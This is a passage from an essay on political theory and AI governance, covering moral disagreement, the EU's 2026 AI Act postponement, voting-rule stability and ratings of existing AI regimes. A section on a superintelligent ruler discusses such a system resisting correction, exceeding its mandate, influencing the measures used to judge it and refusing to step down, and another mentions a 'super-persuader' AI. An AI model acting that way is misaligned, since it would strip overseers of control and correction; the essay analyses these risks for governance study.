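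The essay also argues that people have so far done very little moral reflection, so their views could still diverge widely. Two people who start from the same place will be close together after each walks 10 meters, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Some of today's agreement is the result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. AI advisers could correct factual errors without making people agree, because people would start from different values, choose different ways of reflecting and sometimes ignore advice they disliked.

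Divergence is a problem for the argument from fallibility, because someone who expects open debate to lead her grandchildren to values she finds repellent has a reason to stop the debate now. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests moral trade as an alternative to convergence, with each side giving up what matters less to it. In an extreme example, people with commonsense values would get the Milky Way and utilitarians all the other galaxies we could reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. On a smaller scale, the founder might accept strict incident reporting in exchange for a guaranteed licensing decision within 30 days. Both sides would then need a way to check whether the other was keeping the bargain, and someone to enforce it. Moral trade therefore gives them a reason to want detection and contestability even if their values never converge.

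### The certain, the powerful and the hurried

Suppose the campaigner wins a licensing law and must decide whether to make it easy to change. To her, a good law is worth 100 and a bad one nothing. If the law is easy to change, a bad one will probably be repaired, which raises its value to 80. But opponents also have a 10% chance of overturning a good one, which lowers its expected value to 90. If she puts the chance that the law is bad at 20%, the changeable law is worth 88 to her and the fixed one 80. At 1%, the changeable law is worth about 90 and the fixed one 99. She should prefer the fixed law once she is more than about 89% sure of being right.

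The first premise is therefore weak for people who are very sure of their values, but few of them can be equally sure about everything. The campaigner may have no doubt that AI should slow down and still not know whether this agency will slow it. She would want to know if the agency was approving dangerous models by mistake, so she has a reason to support audits and incident reports even if she opposes letting anyone repeal the law. People who are certain of their values may thus accept detection more readily than contestability, because contestability gives their opponents some power over the outcome.

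A party that can fix its values in place is harder to persuade to accept open rules. Suppose two parties are competing to set AI policy. If the winner can shut the loser out for good, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. If the rules keep challenges open, the winner gets 80 and the loser 40. A party with an even chance of winning expects 60 under open rules and 50 without them, so it should want open rules. Once its chance of winning passes two-thirds, it expects more from shutting the other side out. If each party puts its own chance at 70%, both will reject open rules, although at least one of them must be overconfident.

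Bostrom and colleagues think most people would choose certain control over their own life over a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Such people would want open rules even when they were likely to win. Nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first, so people may be able to agree on open rules now. A company or government that already had a decisive lead would no longer have that reason to agree, and automated surveillance could let it rule without much support from anyone else. The argument gives its rivals a shared reason to prevent such a lead, but gives the leader little reason to share power.

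Someone who thinks delay leads to deaths would object to the second premise. Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a month, and checking it takes six months, so 6,000 people die whom the system would have saved. If a hidden flaw would kill 60,000 people before anyone could stop the system, the check is justified only if it has more than a 10% chance of finding and fixing such a flaw. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care greatly about their own survival, or their family's, may care above all about whether AI arrives in time to save them.

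This is mainly an objection to delay, so it works well against long reviews before release but much less well against correction in general. The same person would want a fast appeal if an agency wrongly refused the system, and would want doctors to report failures once it was in use.

### Europe's postponement

A more basic objection is that something counts as a mistake only by some standard. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who defends democracy as a way of solving problems, gives the example of a community trying to reduce muggings on a bridge. Everyone can count the muggings and agrees that fewer is better. Fuerstein objects that politics is hard because people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it, and that such cases leave this disagreement out.

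In 2026, the European Union made a change to its AI Act that some people call a correction and others an erosion. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. It took effect six days before the old deadline. Most of the Act's transparency rules and its duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

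The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so complying would have cost companies more than expected. When the European Commission first proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules", as quoted in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

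Critics worry most about systems that reach the market before the new dates. These don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other companies afterward. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reports that Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said such a system could stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that companies now have an incentive to rush their riskiest systems to market. Soares also cites two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with nonprofits.

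Others think the EU changed too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the changes mainly gave Brussels more time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the wider effort to loosen digital rules too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far.

Virkkunen sees the mistake as a deadline that came before the standards, Lagodinsky sees it as the postponement, and Raposo sees it as the duties themselves. All three could support an arrangement that corrects mistakes quickly. But an evaluator scoring the EU on correction has to decide what the mistake was before saying whether what happened in July should raise or lower the score.

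### Standards that opponents might share

One reply is that people with opposed values still agree about some harms. The philosopher David Estlund lists war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide as "primary bads" that any reasonable outlook would count as serious. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people would belong on a similar list, and the American bills that define a catastrophe by deaths and damage rely on the same kind of agreement. This agreement helps in judging the worst outcomes but is little help with hiring software. People can also disagree about items on the list, such as when a war is justified.

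Another reply, from Dewey, is to count a choice as a mistake when the people who made it come to see it that way. Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage in the United States, which Americans opposed by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported by 61% to 31% in 2019. He notes that the arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s, and credits the shift to the experience of living alongside openly gay people as their rights expanded. Similarly, a founder who fought incident reporting might come to want it after another company's AI agent broke into her servers. A legislature could make this test harder to manipulate by asking each side, before the vote, to record what would convince that side it had been wrong.

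But a change of mind isn't always an improvement. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people tend to see history as progress toward the values they now hold, because those values are a product of that history. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If a company used one to make the public happy with its products, the public's later approval would not show that the products were good. And the 31% who still opposed same-sex marriage in 2019 would say that the country had changed its mind for the worse. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* warns that accounts which judge democracy by a standard of correctness tend to treat lasting disagreement as error, although it may reveal things that the majority doesn't yet understand.

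Judging an arrangement by its own stated aims is often more practical. The AI Act was meant to provide workable rules from August 2026, but the standards that companies needed to follow them were late. Virkkunen, Lagodinsky and Raposo could all call that a failure without agreeing on how strict the rules should be. The postponement can be judged in the same way, because the European Union said it wanted to ease compliance without reducing protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It will have kept its word if the standards are ready by December 2027 and few risky systems have escaped the duties, but not if companies have rushed hundreds of systems to market to avoid the duties.

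Under the Commission's original proposal, companies would have had to comply within six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, and no later than the dates that the EU eventually adopted. The Council and the Parliament rejected this in favor of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to decide again whether to delay the duties.

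An arrangement can also pass this test by setting modest aims. Under self-governance (S), a company can promise little, so that it rarely fails, or rewrite its promise after failing. Evaluators should therefore use the aims that were in force before a change. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause would then be judged against the old policy, even though it is consistent with the new one. The test doesn't help someone who thinks the aims themselves are wrong.

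Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, tries to avoid identifying mistakes. Under his "impartial instrumentalism," evaluators judge a political system by its tendency to make good decisions, without assuming any one view of justice. In practice, he says, this means favoring systems that give decision-makers knowledge and moral motivation. An evaluator could apply this to AI by asking whether an agency's staff understand the models they test and whether its auditors depend on the companies they audit. The campaigner and the founder can probably agree about expertise, but motivation is harder to agree on because an official who seems conscientious to the campaigner may seem like a zealot to the founder.

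### Choosing a rule by a rule

Even people who share criteria need a procedure for adopting an arrangement, and then a procedure for choosing that procedure. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) say that Buchanan and Tullock avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent. Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to keep them.

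Suppose a nine-member AI commission decides by simple majority, so five votes can change a policy. Five members who like the current policies vote to require six votes in future. One of them later regrets it and joins the other four. Five members now want to restore simple majority, the same number that abolished it, but they need six. The six-vote rule also isn't neutral between opposed values. It favors the campaigner if models need the commission's approval before release, and the founder if models can be released unless the commission blocks them.

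Barbera and Jackson call a rule that requires s votes for change "self-stable" if fewer than s voters prefer any given alternative. Simple majority isn't self-stable on this commission, because five members prefer the six-vote rule.

The model assumes that voters choose a rule before they know which future changes they will support, and that each voter has some probability of supporting a change. If the number of voters is odd and they all have the same probability, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, whatever that probability is. Each voter is then more likely to be in the majority than in the minority, so each wants the majority to win.

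Simple majority may not be self-stable when people differ in how likely they are to favor change. In one example, four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of favoring change, and the other six each have a 99% chance. The six would most like change to require four votes. If exactly four people favor a change, they are almost certainly all from the group of six, so each of the six has nearly a two-thirds chance of being one of them. The four cautious voters would most like a threshold of eight. Under simple majority, which requires six votes, the six can lower the threshold to four, but the four cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

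Some groups have no self-stable rule. In a group of five, suppose three voters have a 50% chance of favoring change, one has 37.5% and one has about 19%. The first three most want to require two votes to pass a change, the fourth wants three and the fifth wants four. At a threshold of three, the first three voters can lower it to two. At two, the last two can raise it back to three. At four, the first four can lower it, and at one or five, all five would support changing it. The group can therefore cycle between thresholds of two and three, much as majority preferences cycle between policies in Condorcet's paradox.

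Barbera and Jackson's solution is a constitution with two rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first rule. A constitution that requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity to change that rule is always self-stable. So is one whose ordinary threshold is the median voter's favorite, if changing it takes at least a simple majority. The common combination of a simple majority for laws and two-thirds for amendments can fail to be self-stable. A constitution that makes its rules easier to change than its policies is especially fragile. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve certain taxes and bonds for schools, but only a simple majority to change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters chose to lower the threshold to 55%.

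Adding a second rule moves the regress up a level, since someone can still ask how to change the rule for changing rules. Self-stability is also not a measure of merit, as Barbera and Jackson make clear. In their model, simple majority gives voters the highest total expected satisfaction even where it isn't self-stable, and a unanimity requirement lets one person who benefits from a bad rule preserve it forever. An arrangement can therefore last because people are content with it or because nobody can correct it.

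People rarely choose an AI arrangement from scratch. Congress and the European Parliament already have rules for passing laws, and the campaigner and the founder may both accept those rules, perhaps because they consider an equal vote fair in itself. Someone who had no say in making those rules can object that starting from them favors whoever won last time. The objection is much stronger if the people making it still can't get the rules changed.

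## Whether a fair procedure matters apart from its results

Someone who supports a vote on AI policy because it gives everybody an equal say values the vote whatever it decides. Instrumentalists think this is a mistake. A law on AI lets some people stop others from building, selling or using things, and punish those who disobey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines Richard Arneson's argument that such power can be justified only by protecting the interests or rights of the people subject to it. A vote is a small share of the same power, because each voter helps to bind the others, so nobody has a right to keep the vote if another arrangement would protect everyone better.

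In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) imagines five strangers stranded on a steep mountain who must rope themselves together, so they can follow only one plan. Three are experienced mountaineers, and the two novices ask for an equal vote because the plan affects everyone equally. Arneson thinks the three should decide, since nobody has a right to a say that makes the decision worse and endangers others. He still sees no right to a vote after changing details that might distort our judgment. The slope can be gentle, so that a mistake means only broken bones or a freezing night. The mountain can be so tall that the climbers spend their whole lives on it, so that the experts' rule is no longer an emergency measure.

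The example leaves out deep disagreement. All five climbers want to get down safely, and their records show who knows how. If two of the experts wanted to settle in different valleys, their climbing skill wouldn't give the group a reason to choose one valley over the other. People choosing an AI regime disagree about goals as well as how to achieve them.

An instrumentalist can judge results by something other than welfare. Arneson considers someone whose goal is a society in which people relate to one another as equals. If a permanent majority in a democracy would vote to subordinate a minority, as Arneson imagines Protestants doing to Catholics in mid-20th-century Northern Ireland, that person could prefer a single leader who holds all political power and uses it to keep everyone else on equal terms.

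Brinkmann (2024), in *An instrumentalist theory of political legitimacy*, argues that outcomes are the main justification for power. According to Oberdiek's (2025) review, the book holds that power is morally permissible to the extent that it promotes justice effectively, and that consent, democracy and fair procedure matter only as means to that end. A government can also be legitimate on this view without anyone having a duty to obey it. Oberdiek notes that Brinkmann gives no definitive account of justice, except that it would be broadly liberal. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing an AI regime, because a safety campaigner, a civil libertarian and a start-up founder could all accept Brinkmann's test and disagree about which regime passes it.

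### Equal standing among people who disagree

Proceduralists start from this kind of disagreement. The campaigner may be right about licensing, but the founder is just as sure she is right about self-governance. When people must share one set of rules and can't agree on it, anyone who insists on her own plan is in a sense claiming to be dictator. The philosopher Peter Singer sees an equal vote as a fair compromise between such claims, and Jeremy Waldron argues that it respects each person's point of view.

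Thomas Christiano adds that people need to be able to see that others are treating them as equals. We are all biased and often wrong about one another's interests. If the campaigner alone decided, she might weigh the founder's interests fairly, but the founder couldn't tell, because they disagree about what those interests are. If they voted instead, both could check that they had one vote each.

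Christiano's argument also implies that a majority can't take away a minority's vote, because that would mean no longer treating everyone publicly as equals. By the same argument, a majority loses authority over a minority that it outvotes every time. Artists who lost every vote on whether companies may train AI on their work would have this reason to object even if the majority meant well.

Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff object to hierarchy. Kolodny argues that the power to use force usually determines who gets other kinds of power, so people with more power to use force have higher social status. Viehoff argues that people must follow the results of an equal procedure if they are to live under common rules without submitting to whoever is stronger. Arneson doubts that distant hierarchy is so bad. He says he doesn't feel bullied by legislators who pass bills he dislikes, mainly because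 he has no personal contact with them.

### The coin toss

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, asks why we don't make laws by tossing a coin if fairness is what matters. A toss is easy, and everyone has an equal chance of changing the result, since nobody can change it. Because hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, Estlund concludes that, in addition to fairness, we expect voters to make better decisions than a coin would.

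Some proceduralists reply that a coin toss lacks the right kind of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano holds that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, and Philip Pettit defends democracy for the freedom it gives people by letting them share control. This reply is harder for Kolodny to make because, as Arneson notes, Kolodny objects to unequal influence, and a coin gives nobody more influence than anyone else. Kolodny can still prefer voting, but only because it leads to better results.

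A lottery looks more attractive for choosing between licensing (L), disclosure (D) and self-governance (S), where the rankings of the campaigner, the libertarian and the founder form a cycle. A random draw would give each of them a one-in-three chance of getting their favorite. But adding the agency with no stated standard for approval to the draw would create a one-in-four chance of choosing an option that all three would reject in favor of L. A lottery can break a deadlock fairly, but people need to discuss the options and discard the bad ones first.

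Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires a procedure to do better than chance at reaching good decisions. It must also be one that all "qualified" points of view could accept as the best, or close to the best, at doing so. Estlund excludes some views as unqualified, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others.

A procedure that meets both requirements can bind people even when its result is wrong. Estlund compares such a procedure to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner he privately thinks is innocent, and a neighbor may not punish an acquitted man he thinks is guilty. If the court drew its verdicts at random, neither would have much reason to respect them. Similarly, a developer might have a duty to obey a licensing agency's mistaken refusal if the agency generally decides well under a law that people with opposed views could accept.

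Most people never agreed to obey their government, but Estlund argues that people can't escape authority by wrongly refusing to accept it. Suppose a friend who has often helped you needs you to clean her garage under her direction, and it would be wrong to refuse. He thinks you then have a duty to do as she asks, even if you don't agree to. Similarly, everyone ought to accept a decent court system, because a society without one would be in serious trouble. The argument is weaker for an AI licensing agency, since people disagree about whether society needs one.

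Doing better than chance is a low standard, but some procedures will fail to meet it. If 10,000 people vote independently between two options, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 49%, the majority will be wrong just as often. Estlund doesn't rely on this calculation, partly because many political choices have more than two options. The calculation also doesn't apply to voters who all learn about AI from the same few sources, because their votes aren't independent.

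Jake Monaghan thinks many theories of this kind require too little reliability. He adds that a procedure that failed predictably can't justify a decision, and that even a highly reliable procedure isn't good enough if its failures fall disproportionately on certain people. Michigan's fraud detector failed predictably, because it could treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for finding fraud. The Dutch benefits system gave higher risk scores to parents without Dutch nationality, so its mistakes probably fell disproportionately on those parents.

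### A ruler whom nobody can remove

Suppose a ruler decides which AI models companies may release. She is right 99% of the time, while the best agency answerable to a legislature would be right 90% of the time. She never abuses her power, but nobody can appeal her decisions or remove her. This arrangement would do very badly on contestability and correction.

An instrumentalist could accept her, but not if her judgment might deteriorate. Suppose each year carries a 2% chance that her judgment permanently becomes no better than a coin toss. After about ten years, her expected accuracy falls below the agency's 90%. Instrumentalists therefore have a good reason to want rulers whom people can remove. But if her judgment were certain to stay as good as it is now, they would have to prefer her.

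Joseph Raz's service conception of authority could also support the ruler. Its test is whether people do better by following an authority than by using their own judgment. Raz adds that a legitimate order replaces some of the reasons people already have, instead of being one more reason to weigh. If a developer would make fewer mistakes by obeying the ruler, she should follow a ban on her model without weighing it against her own assessment. She would have less reason to obey on a type of system she understood better than the ruler did.

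Marmor argues in *Authority Equality and Democracy* that fairness is part of what makes an authority legitimate, and that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power. On that view, a ruler's accuracy isn't enough for legitimacy. Other critics say Raz confuses knowing best with having a right to rule. Raz replies that their objection shows that knowledge is not sufficient for political authority, but doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

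Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which treatment a patient needs, but her right to give it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Likewise, even if one religion is true, its leaders may not force its doctrines on people who reasonably doubt them. Estlund's objection to an expert ruler is weaker if nobody can reasonably doubt her. If she had made nearly faultless decisions for 50 years, and anyone could check them, her rule might be legitimate under his theory.

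Pettit would consider a ruler with uncontrolled power over AI illegitimate even if she created a just society. For him, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with their basic choices, whether or not anyone uses that power. He calls this freedom as non-domination. The ruler dominates developers and users because they depend on her goodwill.

Arneson tests this idea with a troll under a bridge. The troll could stop people from crossing but is firmly disposed never to, and everyone knows this. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates them. But Pettit also says that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and people could easily do that with this troll. Arneson adds that a harmless ruler might be the only protection against private bullies. Someone who cares only about domination could then prefer the ruler, for example if she stops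 AI companies from exploiting users who have nowhere else to go.

Arneson can stipulate that the troll will always be harmless, but people living under a real ruler would have to guess whether she would be. Democracy also leaves people under others' power, in what Estlund calls "a particular pattern of subjection", where each person is subject to the citizens collectively. But citizens can reverse their bad decisions themselves instead of having to hope that a ruler will reverse hers.

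### When the ruler is a superintelligence

In April 2026, Rost examined a version of this case in which the ruler is a superintelligent AI system, far more capable than any human institution. It has authority over only one area, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. People can override, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost assumes that it tries to do its job. In theory, it is much safer than the ruler whom nobody can remove.

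Rost judges this arrangement on six dimensions.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess reasons that they can't follow | New political theory |
| Non-domination | People can't effectively contest a far more capable system | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity, or leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them | The system keeps gaining tasks because it does them better | Enforceable limits with independent review |
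| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Several systems that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers can't evaluate the system's explanations | Better tools for interpreting AI |
| Corrigibility | The system may be able to resist correction | Technical progress, though Rost is unsure |

The failures on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience would persist however people built the system. Rost traces much of the trouble to the assumption, which political theory has never had to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace its leaders. These checks work separately because legislators can judge for themselves how well the bank is doing. If they couldn't, all the checks would fail together. If three independent checks each miss 20%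 of serious mistakes, only 0.8% get past all three. If the checks all depend on an ability that the overseers lack, as many as 20% could.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, with warnings about its limits. The developer kept the scoring method secret, but people could have understood it. Rost thinks only incomprehensible reasoning creates a structural problem, and so accepts that better tools for interpreting AI might change the verdict on legitimacy.

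These results could be evidence against the criteria rather than the ruler. Rost's dimensions come largely from democratic and republican theory, so a ruler nobody understands will predictably do badly on them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same dimensions, and that each failure could reveal either a limit of the theory or a fault in the ruler.

Judging the system by its results doesn't solve the problem, because people would need measures of success and a way to know whether those measures still track what they care about. The system may be the only one able to tell, and it could also influence the measures. Rost's argument therefore seems to weaken the case for the ruler more than the case for procedural criteria, because the main reason to accept such a ruler is that it gets better results, and nobody could confirm that it did. This doesn't show that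 the results would be bad, so someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself without a superintelligent ruler could still take the gamble.

Oversight doesn't always require comparable understanding either. An airline passenger who can't fly a plane can still tell whether it landed safely. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes. A system that counts a country's data centers would be easier to oversee than one that bans AI models, because inspectors can visit the data centers but nobody sees what a banned model would have done.

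Limits of this kind are hard to maintain. A legislature may hand over one more task each time the system does well, and in a crisis the system may exceed its mandate and win approval afterward. Rost contrasts this with ancient Rome, where Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and they lived among people who could punish them for ignoring it. A superintelligent system might have no such reason to step down.

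### What people value in a procedure

Evidence suggests that ordinary people care about procedures as well as results. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from the way a decision is made. In a 2000 study, they analyzed interviews with more than 6,000 Swiss residents, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. They also scored Switzerland's 26 cantons from 1 to 6 on how easily citizens can force or start a public vote. Each extra point on this scale was associated with about 0.11 points more life satisfaction.

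Direct democracy might raise life satisfaction by producing better policies. Frey and Stutzer therefore compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but generally can't vote. The association was about three times as large for citizens, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the right to take part. But the finding may not be reliable, because in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues used newer Swiss data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they accounted for language and religion.

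In 1984, the psychologist Tom Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about their experiences with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People's views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. People who considered the authorities legitimate also reported obeying the law more. The second interview allowed Tyler to control for people's earlier opinions, but survey answers alone can't rule out other explanations.

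An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) provides more direct evidence. Students had to meet a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterward, and others not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure was fairest. Those who commented afterward could no longer affect the target, but they still thought the procedure was fairer than did those who couldn't comment.

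Voting can also change how people behave. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) put students in groups of four and had them play a game in pairs. Each player gained by cheating, but both did better if they both cooperated than if they both cheated. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to introduce the fine. Some groups therefore had the fine because they had voted for it, and others had it by chance.

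In the round after a fine was introduced, 72% of players cooperated if a vote had introduced it, compared with 50% if a computer had. Part of the gap arose because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more cooperative anyway. But even among players who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the vote introduced it and 58% when the computer did. In 2019, Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei confirmed the effect in the original data but didn't find it in a new experiment, where each person's pay depended only on her own work. Voting may therefore matter most when people need to trust one another to cooperate. An instrumentalist, who values procedures only for their results, can welcome the original finding because the vote improved the outcome.

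### Counting a fair say as welfare

If having a say makes people's lives go better, a welfare-based criterion can count that benefit. Suppose the outcomes of licensing are worth 70 units of welfare to each person, and those of disclosure 67. If the chance to challenge developers' published plans is worth another 5 units to each person, disclosure scores higher, at 72 to 70. An evaluator can then prefer the fairer procedure on welfare grounds, but she must not also count its fairness as a separate advantage.

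A welfare criterion can count the satisfaction people get from having a say, but many proceduralists would say this misses their point. Suppose an agency has a chatbot respond warmly to every objection and then deletes all the objections. If this makes people feel heard, the criterion may count it as much as a real say. The criterion can also undervalue a real say. A woman who grew up believing that politics is for men may not mind having no vote, but on Christiano's view she has as strong a claim to one as anyone else.

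An evaluator could avoid both problems by treating equal standing as an objective good. She would then give the fake hearing no value and count the woman's lack of a vote as a loss. But in a utilitarian sum, other people's gains could still outweigh that loss, for example if denying a small minority the vote gave enough people slightly better AI products. Proceduralists see an equal say as something each person can demand from the others, so a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel the demand. Most of them also think results matter to some degree, so they still have to decide how much welfare people should give up for an equal say.

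## Scoring existing AI governance on procedural criteria

In April 2026, Rost rated six existing arrangements on the same six dimensions used to rate the superintelligent ruler. Five of them govern AI: the rules for risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing, the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI, the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies. The sixth is the IAEA's nuclear inspection, the usual model for proposals to inspect AI, which Rost rated on how well it governs nuclear material.

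### Six questions and 36 ratings

Rost asked one question per dimension about every arrangement. The last column shows which of the three procedural criteria each question comes closest to.

| Dimension | Question | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement publicly justify its decisions in terms that people subject to them could reasonably accept? | Partly contestability |
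| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand a justification and impose consequences, and has it done so? | Detection, mixed with the other two |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Correction |
| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively challenge decisions? | Contestability |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority lie at the level that can use it effectively, with room for local choice? | None |
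| Resilience | Does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails? | None |

Rost answered with one of four grades. *Strong* means working institutions meet the requirement, and *adequate* means they meet it with minor gaps. *Strained* means they meet it only partly and can't close the gaps without reform. *Failing* means nothing in place meets the core of the requirement.

| | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
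|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear model (IAEA) | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
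| Voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost fixed the rules for choosing cases before rating any. Each arrangement had to be operating in 2026, have enough primary documents, and add variety in level of government, AI capability, institutional design or policy area. Rost could not read the Chinese texts and so left out China. Rost also left out self-driving cars because they have no comprehensive federal or supranational regime yet.

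The voluntary commitments are a clear case of self-governance (S). The closest case to licensing (L) is the FDA's authorization of medical devices, most of which are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. Disclosure (D) has no case, and California's SB 53 appears only as background to the companies' ratings. The grades are therefore evidence about S but don't provide a comparison of L with D.

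The dimensions fit the three procedural criteria loosely. Detection is only one part of accountability, so an arrangement can get a good accountability grade despite poor detection. Britain's institute got *adequate*, for example, although the country had no effective system for reporting AI incidents. Corrigibility covers correcting an AI system but not replacing a bad rule or the people who made it. Subsidiarity is about how authority is divided between levels of government, which has little to do with finding mistakes. Resilience helps an arrangement keep its capacity to correct mistakes under stress, but it can also help a bad arrangement survive.

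Problems with the same grade can also differ greatly in how hard they are to fix. Sentencing tools and nuclear inspection are both graded *strained* on non-domination. A state could largely fix the problem with sentencing tools by letting defendants inspect and dispute the software's score. The problem with nuclear inspection comes from the power of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would be much harder to change.

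### Ranking by dominance

One arrangement dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The six arrangements form 15 pairs, and in six of these one arrangement dominates the other. Medical-device regulation and the nuclear model each dominate both the UK institute and the voluntary commitments. The sentencing rules and the AI Act each dominate the voluntary commitments, and they tie with each other because their grades are identical. In each of the other eight pairs, each arrangement scores better than the other on at least one dimension.

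The UK institute scores better than the voluntary commitments on five dimensions, but it doesn't dominate them because it scores worse on corrigibility. Rost failed the institute on corrigibility because it can't order a company to change a model, and rated the commitments *strained* because companies can correct their own models. But companies can still correct the models the institute tests. If we rate the whole British arrangement instead of the institute alone, it should get at least *strained* on corrigibility, and it then dominates the voluntary commitments.

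Dominance needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the dimensions. If an evaluator keeps only accountability, corrigibility and non-domination, dominance ranks nine pairs of arrangements, and medical-device regulation dominates the other five. Defenders of a weak arrangement can nearly always find some dimension on which it does well. For example, if a start-up founder adds a seventh dimension for how quickly products reach the public, the voluntary commitments could score highest on it, and then no arrangement would dominate them any more.

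### Adding the grades

Adding the grades produces a complete ranking. If *strong* counts as 3, *adequate* as 2, *strained* as 1 and *failing* as 0, medical-device regulation gets 13 points and the nuclear model 12. The sentencing rules and the AI Act get 9 each, the UK institute 7 and the voluntary commitments 2. But if subsidiarity and resilience count double, the nuclear model leads medical-device regulation by 17 to 16. Rost's evidence does not show which weights are right.

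The numbers are arbitrary too. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, explains that numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so the distances between them mean nothing. Rost's grades rank *strong* above *adequate*, but they don't show whether that step is as large as the one from *failing* to *strained*.

Suppose subsidiarity and resilience count one and a half times as much as the other dimensions. The ranking of medical-device regulation and the nuclear model then depends on the value given to *strong*, even though the order of the grades stays the same. They tie at 14.5 if *strong* is worth 3. The nuclear model leads by 17 to 16.5 if it is worth 4, and medical-device regulation leads by 13.5 to 13.25 if it is worth 2.5.

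With equal weights, however, the ranking is the same whatever numbers we assign to the grades, as long as better grades get higher numbers and each grade is worth the same on every dimension. Medical-device regulation has two *strong* grades, three *adequate* and one *strained*, while the nuclear model has two of each, so the nuclear model always scores lower. The other arrangements also keep their places. The ranking here therefore depends on treating the dimensions as equally important and their grades as equivalent.

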